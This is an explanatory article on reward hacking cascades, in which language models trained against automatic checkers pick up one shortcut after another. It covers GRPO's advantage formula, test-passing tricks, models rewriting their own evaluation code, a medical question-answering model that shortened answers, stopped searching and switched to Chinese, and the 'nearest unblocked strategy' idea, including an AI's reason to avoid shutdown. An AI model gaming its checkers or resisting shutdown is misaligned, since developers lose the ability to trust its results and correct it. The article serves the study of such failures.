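# Reward hacking cascades: how language models move from one shortcut to the next when a checker supplies the reward

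## What is a reward hacking cascade?

A reward hacking cascade is a sequence of shortcuts that a language model learns one after another during reinforcement learning. Each shortcut raises the model's score without the model doing the task its developers intended. When the developers block one shortcut, or it stops raising the score further, another becomes common. The name is recent and few researchers use it, though the pattern is older than language models.

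### Training against a checker

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy receives a prompt, such as a programming exercise, and produces a *rollout*, which is one complete attempt, including any written reasoning, any tool use and the final answer. The same prompt can produce different rollouts because the policy samples from its probabilities. After the rollouts are scored, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable.

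The *checker* is whatever computes that score automatically. For code it may be a suite of tests, and for mathematics a comparison with a known answer. For open-ended writing it may be a classifier or a second language model that grades against a rubric. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that all these arrangements share a weakness. Developers cannot directly measure what they want, so they train the model against a substitute that they can measure. The substitute score is the *proxy reward*, and what the developers want is the *intended goal*. Training changes the model using only the proxy reward.

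A checker can give the same score to two very different pieces of work. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, describes how engineers used an automatic repair system called GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers out of order.

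### How one lucky shortcut gains ground

DeepSeekMath (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group. A rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

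Suppose the prompt is a coding problem that the policy cannot yet solve. Three of four rollouts are honest attempts that fail the tests. The fourth happens to contain a trick that makes the tests pass without solving the problem.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Honest attempt | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Honest attempt | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
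| Shortcut | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.75. Dividing by four gives 0.1875, and the square root of that, about 0.433, is the standard deviation. Dividing the third column by 0.433 gives the fourth. We divide the sum of squares by the size of the group, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Some software divides by one less than that, which would change the advantages to −0.5 and +1.5, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. The signs are the same either way, so the update makes the trick more likely and all three honest attempts less likely.

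When rewards are 0 or 1, a simpler formula gives the same advantages. If *q* is the fraction of the group that passes, *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the advantage of a passing rollout as √((1 − *q*)/*q*) and that of a failing one as −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)). With one pass in four, these are √3 and −1/√3. A passing rollout would get about +2.65 if one in eight passed, and only +1 if half did. A behaviour that earns reward is therefore reinforced most strongly per rollout while it is still rare.

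If every rollout in a group fails, all rewards equal the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A hard problem can stay in this state for a long time until some rollout scores, and the resulting update contains no information about how it scored. The advantages are also zero when every rollout passes, so a shortcut that has spread to the whole group earns full reward but produces no further update on that prompt.

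One update changes the policy only a little, since GRPO clips the size of each step. But a slightly more probable trick appears in slightly more groups, where it can receive a positive advantage again and become more probable still. The model doesn't need to intend to cheat at the start, because it first produces the trick by chance and the updates then reinforce it.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training models to write CUDA kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), reports something close to this example. In early experiments with a small model, the rollouts often copied or called the reference implementation they were supposed to replace. The paper's explanation is that when the model could not write a correct kernel, the hacked kernels were probably the only ones with a positive reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then reinforced them disproportionately.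 The researchers inferred this from what they saw and did not measure it separately, but it is what the formula predicts.

### Reward hacking and related terms

*Reward hacking* occurs when a model improves a proxy reward by exploiting shortcuts instead of solving the intended task (as defined by Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026, in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). *Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but violates its designers' intent. *Reward tampering* is interfering with the mechanism that produces the reward, for example by rewriting the test file.

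The terms overlap a lot, and Wang and colleagues treat them as synonyms or close relatives. A program that prints memorised answers to the known tests is an example of both reward hacking and specification gaming. A program that edits the tests is an example of tampering as well. Definitions also differ on whether the intended goal must suffer. Skalse and colleagues' formal definition from 2022 requires a loss on the true reward, while looser definitions require only that the model bypass the task. An *exploit*, in the loose sense, is any behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the intended goal, and "shortcut" is the everyday word for it.

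### Rewards that honest work can earn only in part

Whether an exploit spreads depends partly on how much of the reward honest work doesn't earn. If a model solves a set of coding tasks honestly 40% of the time, honest work earns an average reward of 0.4, and any behaviour that makes the tests pass can earn the remaining 0.6. A reward is *partly satisfiable* when honest work can earn some of it on the given tasks and exploits can earn the rest.

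GRPO reinforces an exploit that always passes more strongly than honest attempts that sometimes fail. In a group where 40% of the rollouts pass, a pass gets an advantage of about +1.22 and a failure about −0.82. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.4 × 1.22 − 0.6 × 0.82, which is zero apart from rounding. An exploit that always passes gets +1.22 every time, at least while it is rare enough to leave the group's pass rate near 40%. Training also reinforces better honest methods and may raise their pass rate, but the exploit gets its full advantage even before they improve.

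An exploit would add no reward if the model solved every task honestly, and it would be the only source of reward if the model solved none, as in the four-rollout example. A reward can also be partly satisfiable because the checker is at fault. For instance, if a test rejects correct solutions, even a highly skilled model can't earn the full reward honestly.

*Kevin* treated reward hacking as a sign that the model was too weak for its tasks, and switched to a larger, more capable one. The reward hacking became subtler but continued. When tasks required merging several operations into one efficient kernel, the stronger model merged only the trivial operations and left the expensive ones, such as convolutions, to the existing library. The researchers then gave zero reward to any answer that used the library's functional operators.

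### From one exploit to a cascade

A *cascade* is a sequence of exploits within one training effort, in which each new exploit becomes common after an earlier one is closed or stops yielding more reward. The definition depends on the order in which the exploits appear. If a developer finds five exploits in a finished model but nobody recorded when each appeared, the list proves that the checker had at least five holes but is no evidence that closing one led to the next.

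Cascades arise in two ways, and each requires different evidence. In a *patch-driven sequence*, each new exploit follows a *patch*, which is any change developers make to the reward, prompt, environment or monitoring to stop a known exploit. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports such a sequence of three shortcuts in a model that answers medical questions. The new exploit might have appeared anyway, so a researcher would need a comparison run without the patch to rule that out.

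In an *unpatched sequence*, the exploits change even though the reward stays fixed. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied two models on coding tasks in an environment that let them rewrite the code that evaluated them. Both models first tried to rewrite this code but failed because they inserted test cases that their own solutions could not pass. They went back to solving the tasks honestly for a while, but this rarely earned reward, and they returned to hacking with different strategies, this time successfully. Wu and Tang attribute the return to the scarcity of honest reward. The case is a slightly irregular cascade because the early exploit never earned any reward, but it suggests that a policy can move from one exploit to another without a patch.

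*Kevin* does not fit neatly into one category. The subtler exploit appeared after a repair, but the repair replaced the model, so no single policy moved from the old behaviour to the new one.

#### An example from before language models

The best-known early exploits come from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. Some scored well on speed by growing tall and falling over, and others exploited errors in the simulated physics. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that after Sims patched the physics errors, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physical laws, so they are not a good example of a cascade.

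Peter Krčah's later work on jumping creatures is a better example. Sims and Krčah are both co-authors of the collection, which Lehman, Clune and colleagues compiled from first-hand accounts and fact-checked. Krčah wanted creatures that jump as high as possible, and he scored each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally, though, the winner was a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

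Krčah changed the measure to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started closest to it, so that creatures would score nothing for height alone. Some creatures then scored almost ten times better than before, and they were again extremely tall, each with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first. The foot, which was the block that the new measure tracked, swung high into the air.

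In this example, which involved no language model, a repair closed one exploit and another followed. Krčah applied the new measure in a fresh set of experiments, so the episode shows that the repaired score could also be exploited, but it cannot show a population of towers turning into somersaulting poles.

#### Many steps, one exploit

A cascade unfolds over training and is easy to confuse with a long chain of actions inside a single episode. The same collection describes a program that researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The program finished the first level in a particular sequence that kept the game from moving on to the next level. The platforms blinked and the program kept gaining points, raising the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The trick needs many moves in the right order, but it is a single exploit because no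 move pays off as an exploit by itself.

An agent can also try several exploits in a row during one task. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, Rogero (2026) writes that AI agents "often escalate" when one avenue for cheating closes. For example, agents that cannot find leaked answers on the web may turn to the test's source code. When this happens within a single attempt, the model's parameters do not change, and the agent is using habits it already has. The new exploit becomes part of a cascade only if training then makes it common. Rogero also draws on incidents involving different models at different companies, which cannot show how any one policy changed over time.

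#### The name and the evidence

Few papers call this pattern a "cascade". Ji and colleagues compare their system with five others that use or study automatic verification, and they judge that none of the five isolates a cascade as a main finding, though they credit one, Search-R1, with a partial case. Wu and Tang use the term "rebound". Wang and colleagues describe co-adaptation between policies and evaluators, a broader idea in which the two adjust to each other and settle on shared blind spots. Other papers, such as *Kevin*, are about something else and describe the pattern in a paragraph without naming it. Most of the evidence on cascades comes from such papers, where researchers were usually trying to get a model to train properly and recorded the order of the exploits only in passing.

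## What happened in the experiment that described a three-step cascade?

Ji and colleagues found the cascade in May 2026 while trying to build a better medical question-answering system. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, to search the medical literature before answering. The reward included a claim checker, meant to reward statements more when the model's sources supported them. The first checker gave almost no usable signal. With a stronger one, the answers became very short, then the model stopped searching, and finally it answered mostly in Chinese.

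### How the model answered a question

On each turn, the policy can send a query to a search tool, submit a draft to the checker or give its final answer. The search tool returns the five closest passages from an index of 26 million, most of them from abstracts of biomedical papers. If the policy has a check left when it gives its final answer, the system checks that answer automatically.

The checker splits the answer into claims and compares each claim with the retrieved passages. It labels a claim *entailed* if the passages support it, *contradicted* if they conflict with it and *neutral* if they do neither. The system turns these labels into a score, φ, which runs from −1 to +1. The *support rate* is the share of claims that the checker labels entailed.

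Ji and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,479 questions from four datasets and compared the answers with references written by physicians, which are usually longer than 500 characters. They measured similarity with token F1, which counts shared words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning and so gives credit for paraphrases.

### What the reward paid for

The reward for an answer is

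R = r_base × (1 + αφ) + P_fmt

The base reward, r_base, depends on how closely the answer matches the reference and whether it has the right form. The checker's score then raises or lowers the base reward, and the constant α sets how strongly. In the main runs α is 1, so full support doubles the base reward and full contradiction reduces it to zero. P_fmt is a penalty for answers that are very short or lack the tags that mark a final answer.

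The base reward has three parts:

r_base = 0.583 × exact match + 0.25 × F1 + 0.167 × format score

Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. This is reasonable for a one-word answer, but a model will almost never reproduce several sentences of a physician's reply word for word, so more than half of the base reward is practically out of reach. F1 is the harmonic mean of two fractions, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The trained 7B models averaged only about 0.18 to 0.22 on F1. The format score is easy to earn in full. It is 0 without answer tags and 0.5 for an answer under 20 characters, then rises to 1 at 80 characters.

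The table below uses invented answers and assumes a 500-character reference that contains a quarter of the words in the longer answers. The full answer has 394 characters and the cut one has 130. An entailed claim scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1, and φ is the average of these scores.

| Answer | F1 | r_base | φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 80 characters, one entailed claim | 0 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.33 |
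| Full answer, three claims entailed and one contradicted | 0.22 | 0.222 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| The same answer cut to its safest claim | 0.10 | 0.192 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Full answer, all four claims entailed | 0.22 | 0.222 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Word-for-word copy of the reference, all entailed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |

The reward is partly satisfiable because a good answer in the model's own words earns less than a quarter of the maximum. A wrong answer can also earn most of what a good one does. The 80-character answer in the first row might state a true fact about the drug without addressing what the patient asked, but it earns as much as a full answer with one bad claim.

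Ji and colleagues multiplied the checker's score by the base reward to prevent this. They argue that a wrong answer has a base reward near zero, so the checker's approval adds almost nothing. But the format score alone gives any tagged answer of 80 characters a base reward of 0.167, and the checker can double that.

They explain the short answers by saying that fewer claims mean fewer contradictions. This is true of the total, but φ is an average. If every claim has a 90% chance of being entailed and a 10% chance of being contradicted, the expected φ is 0.8 whether the answer makes one claim or ten. Shortening the answer raises the expected φ only if it removes the claims most likely to fail. In the table, cutting the answer to its safest claim raises the reward from 0.33 to 0.38, even though it halves the F1. With these figures, the same cut lowers the reward if the full answer's φ is above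 about 0.73, as it would be for an answer with four sound claims.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe the same incentive to be brief when training models to write long factual answers, because a single correct fact has perfect precision and is much easier to produce than fifty. To correct for this, they divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so that one correct claim scores 0.5 and fifty score 0.98. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on this term alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer. However, a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that some of the added facts were less relevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce the method with a tenth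 of the training, and supported claims in biographies fell slightly, from 12.1 to 10.9. So the correction reduces the incentive to be brief, but it may not be enough to keep answers long.

### The checker that gave no signal

The first checker was Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model. Ji and colleagues took its verdict from the probabilities it gave to the three labels, and it classified 97–99% of claims as neutral. Neutral claims make φ zero, which leaves only the base reward and the penalty. Ji and colleagues call this *checker signal collapse*.

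The researchers traced the 0% support rate to three faults. The system cut the retrieved passages to one or two sentences before passing them to the checker, and allowing longer passages raised the rate to 35.7%. The "claims" were whole sentences that often contained several statements, and splitting them into separate statements brought the rate to 37.5%. The rest of the shortfall came from the scoring method. When GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, judged the claims instead, the rate rose to between 65.6% and 77.5%.

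A much smaller checker had none of these problems. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a model with 110 million parameters, to classify pairs of clinical statements. It labelled 54.0% of claims as entailed, against 86.1% when GPT-4o-mini both extracted and judged the claims. The researchers call the classifier's signal "moderate" and GPT-4o-mini's "strong". These words describe how often each checker approves the policy's claims, and a high approval rate can result from leniency.

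The collapsed checker did little harm. The model trained with it had a BERTScore of 0.599, compared with 0.600 for the classifier and 0.591 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.1% of the model's claims to be supported. Ji and colleagues think the checking routine helped by getting the model to format its answers properly, even though the verdicts were useless. Nearly 99% of the model's answers had valid tags, against 58.6% for a model trained to search without a checker.

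### Four repairs

The cascade appeared when GPT-4o-mini became the checker. Ji and colleagues describe three exploits, but their summary table has four rows because the model went back to giving short answers.

| Training setup | What the model did | Next repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini checker | Answers fell from 394 to 130 characters | Format penalty |
| With format penalty | 98% of samples made no search | Bonus of 0.1 for searching |
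| With search bonus | Answers were short again, at 141 characters | Limits on searches, checks and turns |
| With limits | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese | Instruction to answer in English |

The format penalty subtracted 0.5 for missing tags and 0.3 for an answer under 50 characters. Average length rose to 216 characters, recovering about a third of the earlier drop. The penalty could directly affect only the shortest answers, because a typical answer of 130 characters was well over the 50-character minimum and earned the full format score.

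Next, the policy stopped searching and answered from the model's existing knowledge. It isn't obvious why this raised the reward. In their evaluation, Ji and colleagues count support as zero when the model has retrieved nothing. If the reward worked the same way, an answer without a search would still earn the base reward but could not have it doubled. Skipping the search would then raise the reward only if searching tended to produce more contradictions than support.

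The search bonus brought the share of samples with a search up to 96.6%. The bonus of 0.1 is large in this system. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.184 on the test questions, which adds 0.25 × 0.184 × 2 = 0.092 to the reward when every claim is entailed. Searching therefore added slightly more reward than the answer's word overlap with the reference, even if the search results were useless. Answers also shrank to 141 characters, which undid most of the gain from the first repair. The bonus was the same for long and short answers, so it gave the model no direct incentive to shorten them.

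The third repair sorted questions by difficulty, using simple features such as length and the number of clinical keywords. The model could use up to one search, one check and three turns on an easy question, and up to four searches, three checks and seven turns on a hard one. These limits do not reward longer answers. They may also have worked against the previous repair, since in a separate comparison they cut the average number of searches per question from 0.94 to 0.31. BERTScore did not fall, so many of the lost searches may have been unnecessary.

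#### Why Chinese?

With the limits in place, 64.4% of the answers were in Chinese, although all the training data was in English. Ji and colleagues argue that Chinese answers scored about as high on F1 as English ones while avoiding being marked as contradictions by a checker set up for English.

The first half of this explanation is hard to accept. A Chinese answer shares almost no words with an English reference, so its F1 should be close to zero. An English answer with an F1 of 0.2 has a base reward of 0.217, against 0.167 for a Chinese answer with a full format score. Even if the checker approved every Chinese claim, the Chinese answer would earn 0.33, and the English answer would earn more whenever its φ was above about 0.54. Answering in Chinese could still earn a higher reward, but only if the checker approved Chinese claims much more often than English ones.

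One way to check is to compare the rewards for Chinese and English answers to the same question. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model trained on English and Indian languages. When the rollouts for one prompt included both scripts, those in Latin script received 0.168 more reward on average. If Ji and colleagues are right, the Chinese answers in their mixed groups should have received more reward than the English ones.

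The language may also have drifted without any reward for the change. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewarding only the final answer lets a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary language. This explanation doesn't carry over directly, because Ji and colleagues' reward did score the text that turned Chinese. But the base reward favoured English by only about 0.05, which gave the model little incentive to stay in English.

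Ji and colleagues removed the Chinese answers by adding "Always respond in English" to the prompt and retraining the model from scratch. As with Krčah's jumping creatures, the repair started a fresh run under changed rules instead of changing an already trained policy. The new model had an F1 of 0.203. They warn that the cascade may contain more shortcuts they have not found.

### The same changes without repairs

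Ji and colleagues write that each countermeasure exposed the next shortcut. A comparison run in their appendix can test this claim. They trained the model with the GPT-4o-mini checker for 377 steps without countermeasures and plotted its behaviour over time.

| Approximate step | Change in the run without repairs |
|---|---|
| 50 | The checker's average reward levels off |
| 60 | Answers become much shorter |
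| 110 | Searches become less frequent |
| 140 | Text that is not English begins to appear |

All three behaviours appeared in the same order without any patches. The format penalty was therefore not necessary for search avoidance, and the limits on turns were not necessary for the switch to Chinese. This weakens the explanation in Ji and colleagues' main text that the patches drove the cascade.

The repairs may still have affected how far each behaviour went. The appendix figure isn't enough to tell, partly because it measures language differently. It counts rollouts with any non-English text during training, when the model samples its words at random, whereas the 64.4% comes from a test in which the model always chose its most probable next word. The best remaining sign that one repair disturbed another is that short answers returned after the search bonus, but each number in that comparison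 comes from a single run.

In the run without repairs, the checker's reward levelled off before the answers became short. If the later changes did not raise that reward, it is odd to call them exploits, so this run is also not a clear case of one exploit replacing another.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may explain this. Four rollouts with rewards of 0.400, 0.400, 0.400 and 0.401 get almost the same advantages as four with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Once most answers score about the same, a trivial difference can push the policy as hard as a real success did earlier in training. The policy might then move towards short or Chinese answers for a negligible gain, or for no consistent gain. The figure shows only averages, so readers can't tell this apart from a real exploit. It is good evidence that the behaviours arose in a certain order, but weaker evidence that each one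 increased the reward.

### Did the strong checker cause it?

Ji and colleagues conclude that a strong signal leads to the cascade and a moderate one avoids it. Their best evidence is that the run with the small classifier showed none of the four changes, unlike the run without repairs. The classifier-trained model also kept searching on unfamiliar tests. On MIRAGE, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, it averaged 1.2 searches and got 58.3% right, while the model trained with GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.2 searches and got 52.1%.

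They also point to another medical system, *EvidenceRL* (2026), as an example of the safer, moderate kind. It uses a similar classifier with GRPO, and its answers became more accurate and better supported by evidence during training. But it also matches medical answers by meaning, which is much easier to achieve than an exact match. Its training may have gone well because honest work could earn more of the reward.

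Besides approving at different rates, GPT-4o-mini and the classifier divide answers into claims differently, and one may be easier to fool. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also used GPT-4o-mini to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts, but as an example of a weak checker. Its judgements agreed with those of a reference panel 76–82% of the time, compared with 92% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The undeserved share of the credit that GPT-4o-mini newly gave started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. With the more accurate checker, that share stayed between 15% and 21% on medical prompts. Grading against a rubric is a different task from checking claims against passages, so this doesn't refute Ji and colleagues, but it suggests that their trouble may have come from a checker that was too lenient.

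Two of the three behaviours also turn up without any claim checker:

- **Short answers.** *LIFT* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO against a program that checks only whether an answer obeys formal instructions, such as nesting quotation marks three levels deep. The median answer fell from 114 words to 18 by step 390.
- **Skipped steps.** Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained the same model to search and answer with F1 as its only reward. A missing answer earned zero, just like a wrong one, and the policy stopped answering. Penalties of 0.1 for skipping the search and 0.1 for skipping the answer fixed this, and average accuracy rose from 0.391 to 0.429.

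#### The evidence from other models

Ji and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. With this model, the small classifier approved 85.3% of claims, about the same share as GPT-4o-mini had approved with the larger model. This is a strong signal by their definition, but they saw no cascade. They suggest that the smaller model had fewer shortcuts available.

This result counts against the simple claim that strong signals cause cascades, though the check for a cascade was not very sensitive. For that check, Ji and colleagues relied on the smaller model's properly tagged answers and its F1 of 0.217. Proper tagging is weak evidence here, since the 7B model trained with GPT-4o-mini also tagged 98.3% of its answers.

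The researchers also write that the classifier's support rates of 54.0% and 85.3% came from the same pairs of claims and evidence. That can't be literally true, because a fixed classifier always gives the same pair the same label. The two policies must have written different claims or found different passages. A high support rate can therefore mean that the policy sticks closely to its sources, which is what the researchers wanted.

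Llama-3.1-8B's problem was invalid tags rather than a switch to Chinese. When GPT-4o-mini was the checker, only half of Llama's answers had valid tags, and on one set of medical questions only 14.9% did.

Some of the other results for Qwen3-4B are unreliable. With a hybrid checker, in which GPT-4o-mini extracts the claims and a separate model judges them, the support rate is 53.2% in the main table but 93.0% in the appendix. With GPT-4o-mini alone, it is 87.2% in the main table and 82.0% in the appendix. According to the appendix, the researchers also postponed running Qwen3-4B with these two checkers because they lacked computing power. The 85.3% figure for the classifier is the same in both places, so the counterexample still holds.

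#### Changing the checker's weight

If a strong checker causes the damage, giving it more weight should increase the damage. Ji and colleagues therefore predicted that as the checker's weight, α, rose, BERTScore would fall steadily with GPT-4o-mini as the checker and hold steady with the classifier.

| α | GPT-4o-mini: BERTScore | GPT-4o-mini: F1 | Classifier: BERTScore | Classifier: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
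| 0.5 | 0.547 | 0.187 | 0.531 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.591 | 0.184 | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.173 | 0.545 | 0.142 |

Neither prediction held for BERTScore. With GPT-4o-mini, the lowest score came at the lowest weight, and scores varied more with the classifier than with GPT-4o-mini. The classifier gave a higher BERTScore than GPT-4o-mini only at α = 1, the setting used in the main results. F1 fit the theory a little better because it fell slightly with GPT-4o-mini as α rose, but it fell much more with the classifier.

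Each setting was trained only once, so chance could account for much of the pattern. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the difference of 0.009 between 0.600 and 0.591 is within plausible noise. Two of their other runs suggest how large the noise might be. One kept the checking routine but set α to zero, and its model had a BERTScore of 0.576. The other used the collapsed checker, whose φ was almost always zero, so the reward should have been nearly the same, but its model scored 0.599. This isn't a clean repeat, because the models saw different feedback from their checkers as they worked, but the difference of 0.023 is more than twice the difference between the "moderate" and "strong" checkers.

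To get closer to the cause, Ji and colleagues suggest adjusting the small classifier to approve about 80% of claims while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. If the answers then became short and the searches stopped, the approval rate would be a much more convincing explanation than anything specific to GPT-4o-mini.

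## Why does closing one exploit lead to another?

Exploits compete with one another as well as with honest work, so the exploit that earns the most reward can keep the others rare. When developers close it, the others only have to earn more reward than honest work, which is easy if honest work often fails. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers and is far simpler than real training.

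### A model with two exploits

Suppose a policy can respond to its tasks in three ways:

| Behaviour | Starting probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.989 | 0.4 |
| Exploit A | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Exploit B | 0.001 | 0.9 |

Each behaviour grows in proportion to

p(0) × exp(r × t)

where p(0) is its starting probability, r is its average reward and t is the amount of training, in arbitrary units. Dividing each result by the sum of all three turns them into probabilities. Under this rule, a behaviour becomes more common whenever it earns more than the policy's current average. GRPO makes a similar comparison within each group of rollouts.

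Exploit A overtakes honest work when 0.01 × exp(t) = 0.989 × exp(0.4t), which gives exp(0.6t) = 98.9, or t ≈ 7.7. The table shows the probabilities at other times. In the last column, developers remove A at that moment, and the other two behaviours split its probability in proportion to their own.

| Time | Honest work | Exploit A | Exploit B | B if developers remove A now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
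| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 16.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 78.0% | 2.9% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 1.2% | 96.7% | 2.2% | 64.6% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 95.7% |

While A is available, B never reaches 3%, and it eventually becomes rarer. Developers who looked only at common behaviours would see a single exploit. But B earns 0.5 more reward than honest work, so its share keeps growing relative to that of honest work.

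B overtakes honest work at t ≈ 13.8 whether the developers remove A at the start or at t = 10. If they wait until t = 20, B immediately makes up almost 96% of the policy's behaviour, and honest work never regains the lead.

The patch makes B spread faster without changing B itself. Just before the patch at t = 10, the policy's average reward is 0.88, so B earns only 0.02 more than average and barely spreads. Removing A lowers the average to 0.47, so B now earns 0.43 more than average and spreads quickly.

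A real patch is more likely to cut A's reward than to delete the behaviour. If A's reward drops to zero at t = 10, A fades gradually and stays more common than honest work until t ≈ 13.5. B still overtakes honest work at t ≈ 13.8, because the ratio of B to honest work does not depend on A. Honest work is therefore the most common behaviour only between t ≈ 13.5 and t ≈ 13.8.

The outcome depends heavily on how much reward honest work earns. If it earned 0.8 instead of 0.4, B would not overtake it until t ≈ 69, even with A gone from the start. If it earned 1.0, A would stay about a hundredth as common as honest work, and B would become rarer relative to honest work.

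### What the model leaves out

The model updates every behaviour continuously, but real training uses a limited number of rollouts. B initially appears in one rollout in a thousand, so a short run might never sample it, and chance affects which exploit becomes common. In the model, a behaviour with a starting probability of zero also stays at zero, whereas a real policy may learn an exploit that it could not have produced at the start.

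In the model, the three behaviours are also mutually exclusive, whereas real exploits can often be combined. In Ji and colleagues' medical experiment, a single answer could be short, in Chinese and written without a search. Exploits that combine in this way can spread one after another with no patch, as they did in the run without repairs. In the model, by contrast, B would stay rare as long as A kept earning reward.

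The growth rule probably exaggerates B's head start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, for a simple policy with exact rather than sampled updates. When each output has its own parameter, that parameter changes in proportion to the output's advantage multiplied by its current probability, so the parameters of rare outputs change very little. Under this equation, for the three behaviours above, the ratio of B to honest work grows about 11-fold by the time A overtakes honest work, compared with 46-fold under the original rule. B still gains on honest work because A's success raises the average reward, which makes honest work less likely.

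Finally, a language model uses the same parameters for all its behaviours, so reinforcing one behaviour can make others more or less likely.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The idea that blocking one behaviour leads to a similar one is older than the training of language models against checkers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it the *nearest unblocked strategy*. The entry of that name on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas, illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness.

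At first the AI tells jokes and takes out people's rubbish. As it becomes more capable, its plans include giving people heroin. The programmers penalise this, and its next plan is to give people cocaine. When they penalise every prohibited drug, it starts designing one that is not on the list. After further penalties, its plans include building a machine to administer heroin, paying humans to administer it and advertising the drug. Each new plan is close to the last one but is not covered by the latest penalty.

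In this story, the new plans appear because the AI keeps getting smarter. In the worked model, by contrast, both exploits are available from the start and the policy's abilities don't change. Both processes could happen in one training run, since training can make a model more capable while reinforcing exploits it already has.

Arbital gives three conditions for the problem:

1. The AI must be searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, so that blocking one solution leads the search to another.
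2. The set of possible solutions must be too complicated for the programmers to describe every alternative correctly.
3. The programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want.

Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a player forbidden to use the centre square has no close substitute for it. Chess fails the third, because a program can have an exact definition of a win. Training a model to write code against a set of tests usually meets all three conditions, because the training algorithm searches, countless programs pass any given set of tests, and the tests cover only some of the inputs that matter.

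In the worked model, B follows A because of B's reward and starting probability. B need not resemble A, so the word "nearest" is too strong. The three behaviours in Ji and colleagues' cascade, for example, have little in common.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader called Paul largely agreed with the reasoning but doubted that anyone would build such a system. He thought an AI told to maximise something, minus an improvised penalty for bad solutions, looked "totally doomed", so sensible researchers would try other designs. Yudkowsky's entry concerns much more powerful systems than today's language models, but Ji and colleagues' reward had roughly the form Paul described once it included the format penalty.

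Arbital's *Patch resistance* uses the related term "patch resistance" for a problem that simple fixes tend to recreate somewhere else, though such a problem may still have a solution. One cause is that some strategies help with almost any goal. For example, an AI may have a reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goal is, and blocking one way of avoiding shutdown leaves that reason in place. The other cause is that people want something complicated and have given the AI a much simpler description of it, so correcting one error in the description leaves other differences from what they want. Automatic checkers mostly face this second difficulty. For example, a checker that counts supported claims still doesn't measure whether the answer helps a patient.

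### Can a patch make a reward unhackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is completely safe to optimise. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders. Writing J₁ and J₂ for the average total reward that a policy earns under each function, this means there are policies π and π′ with

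J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*, and raising one can never lower the other.

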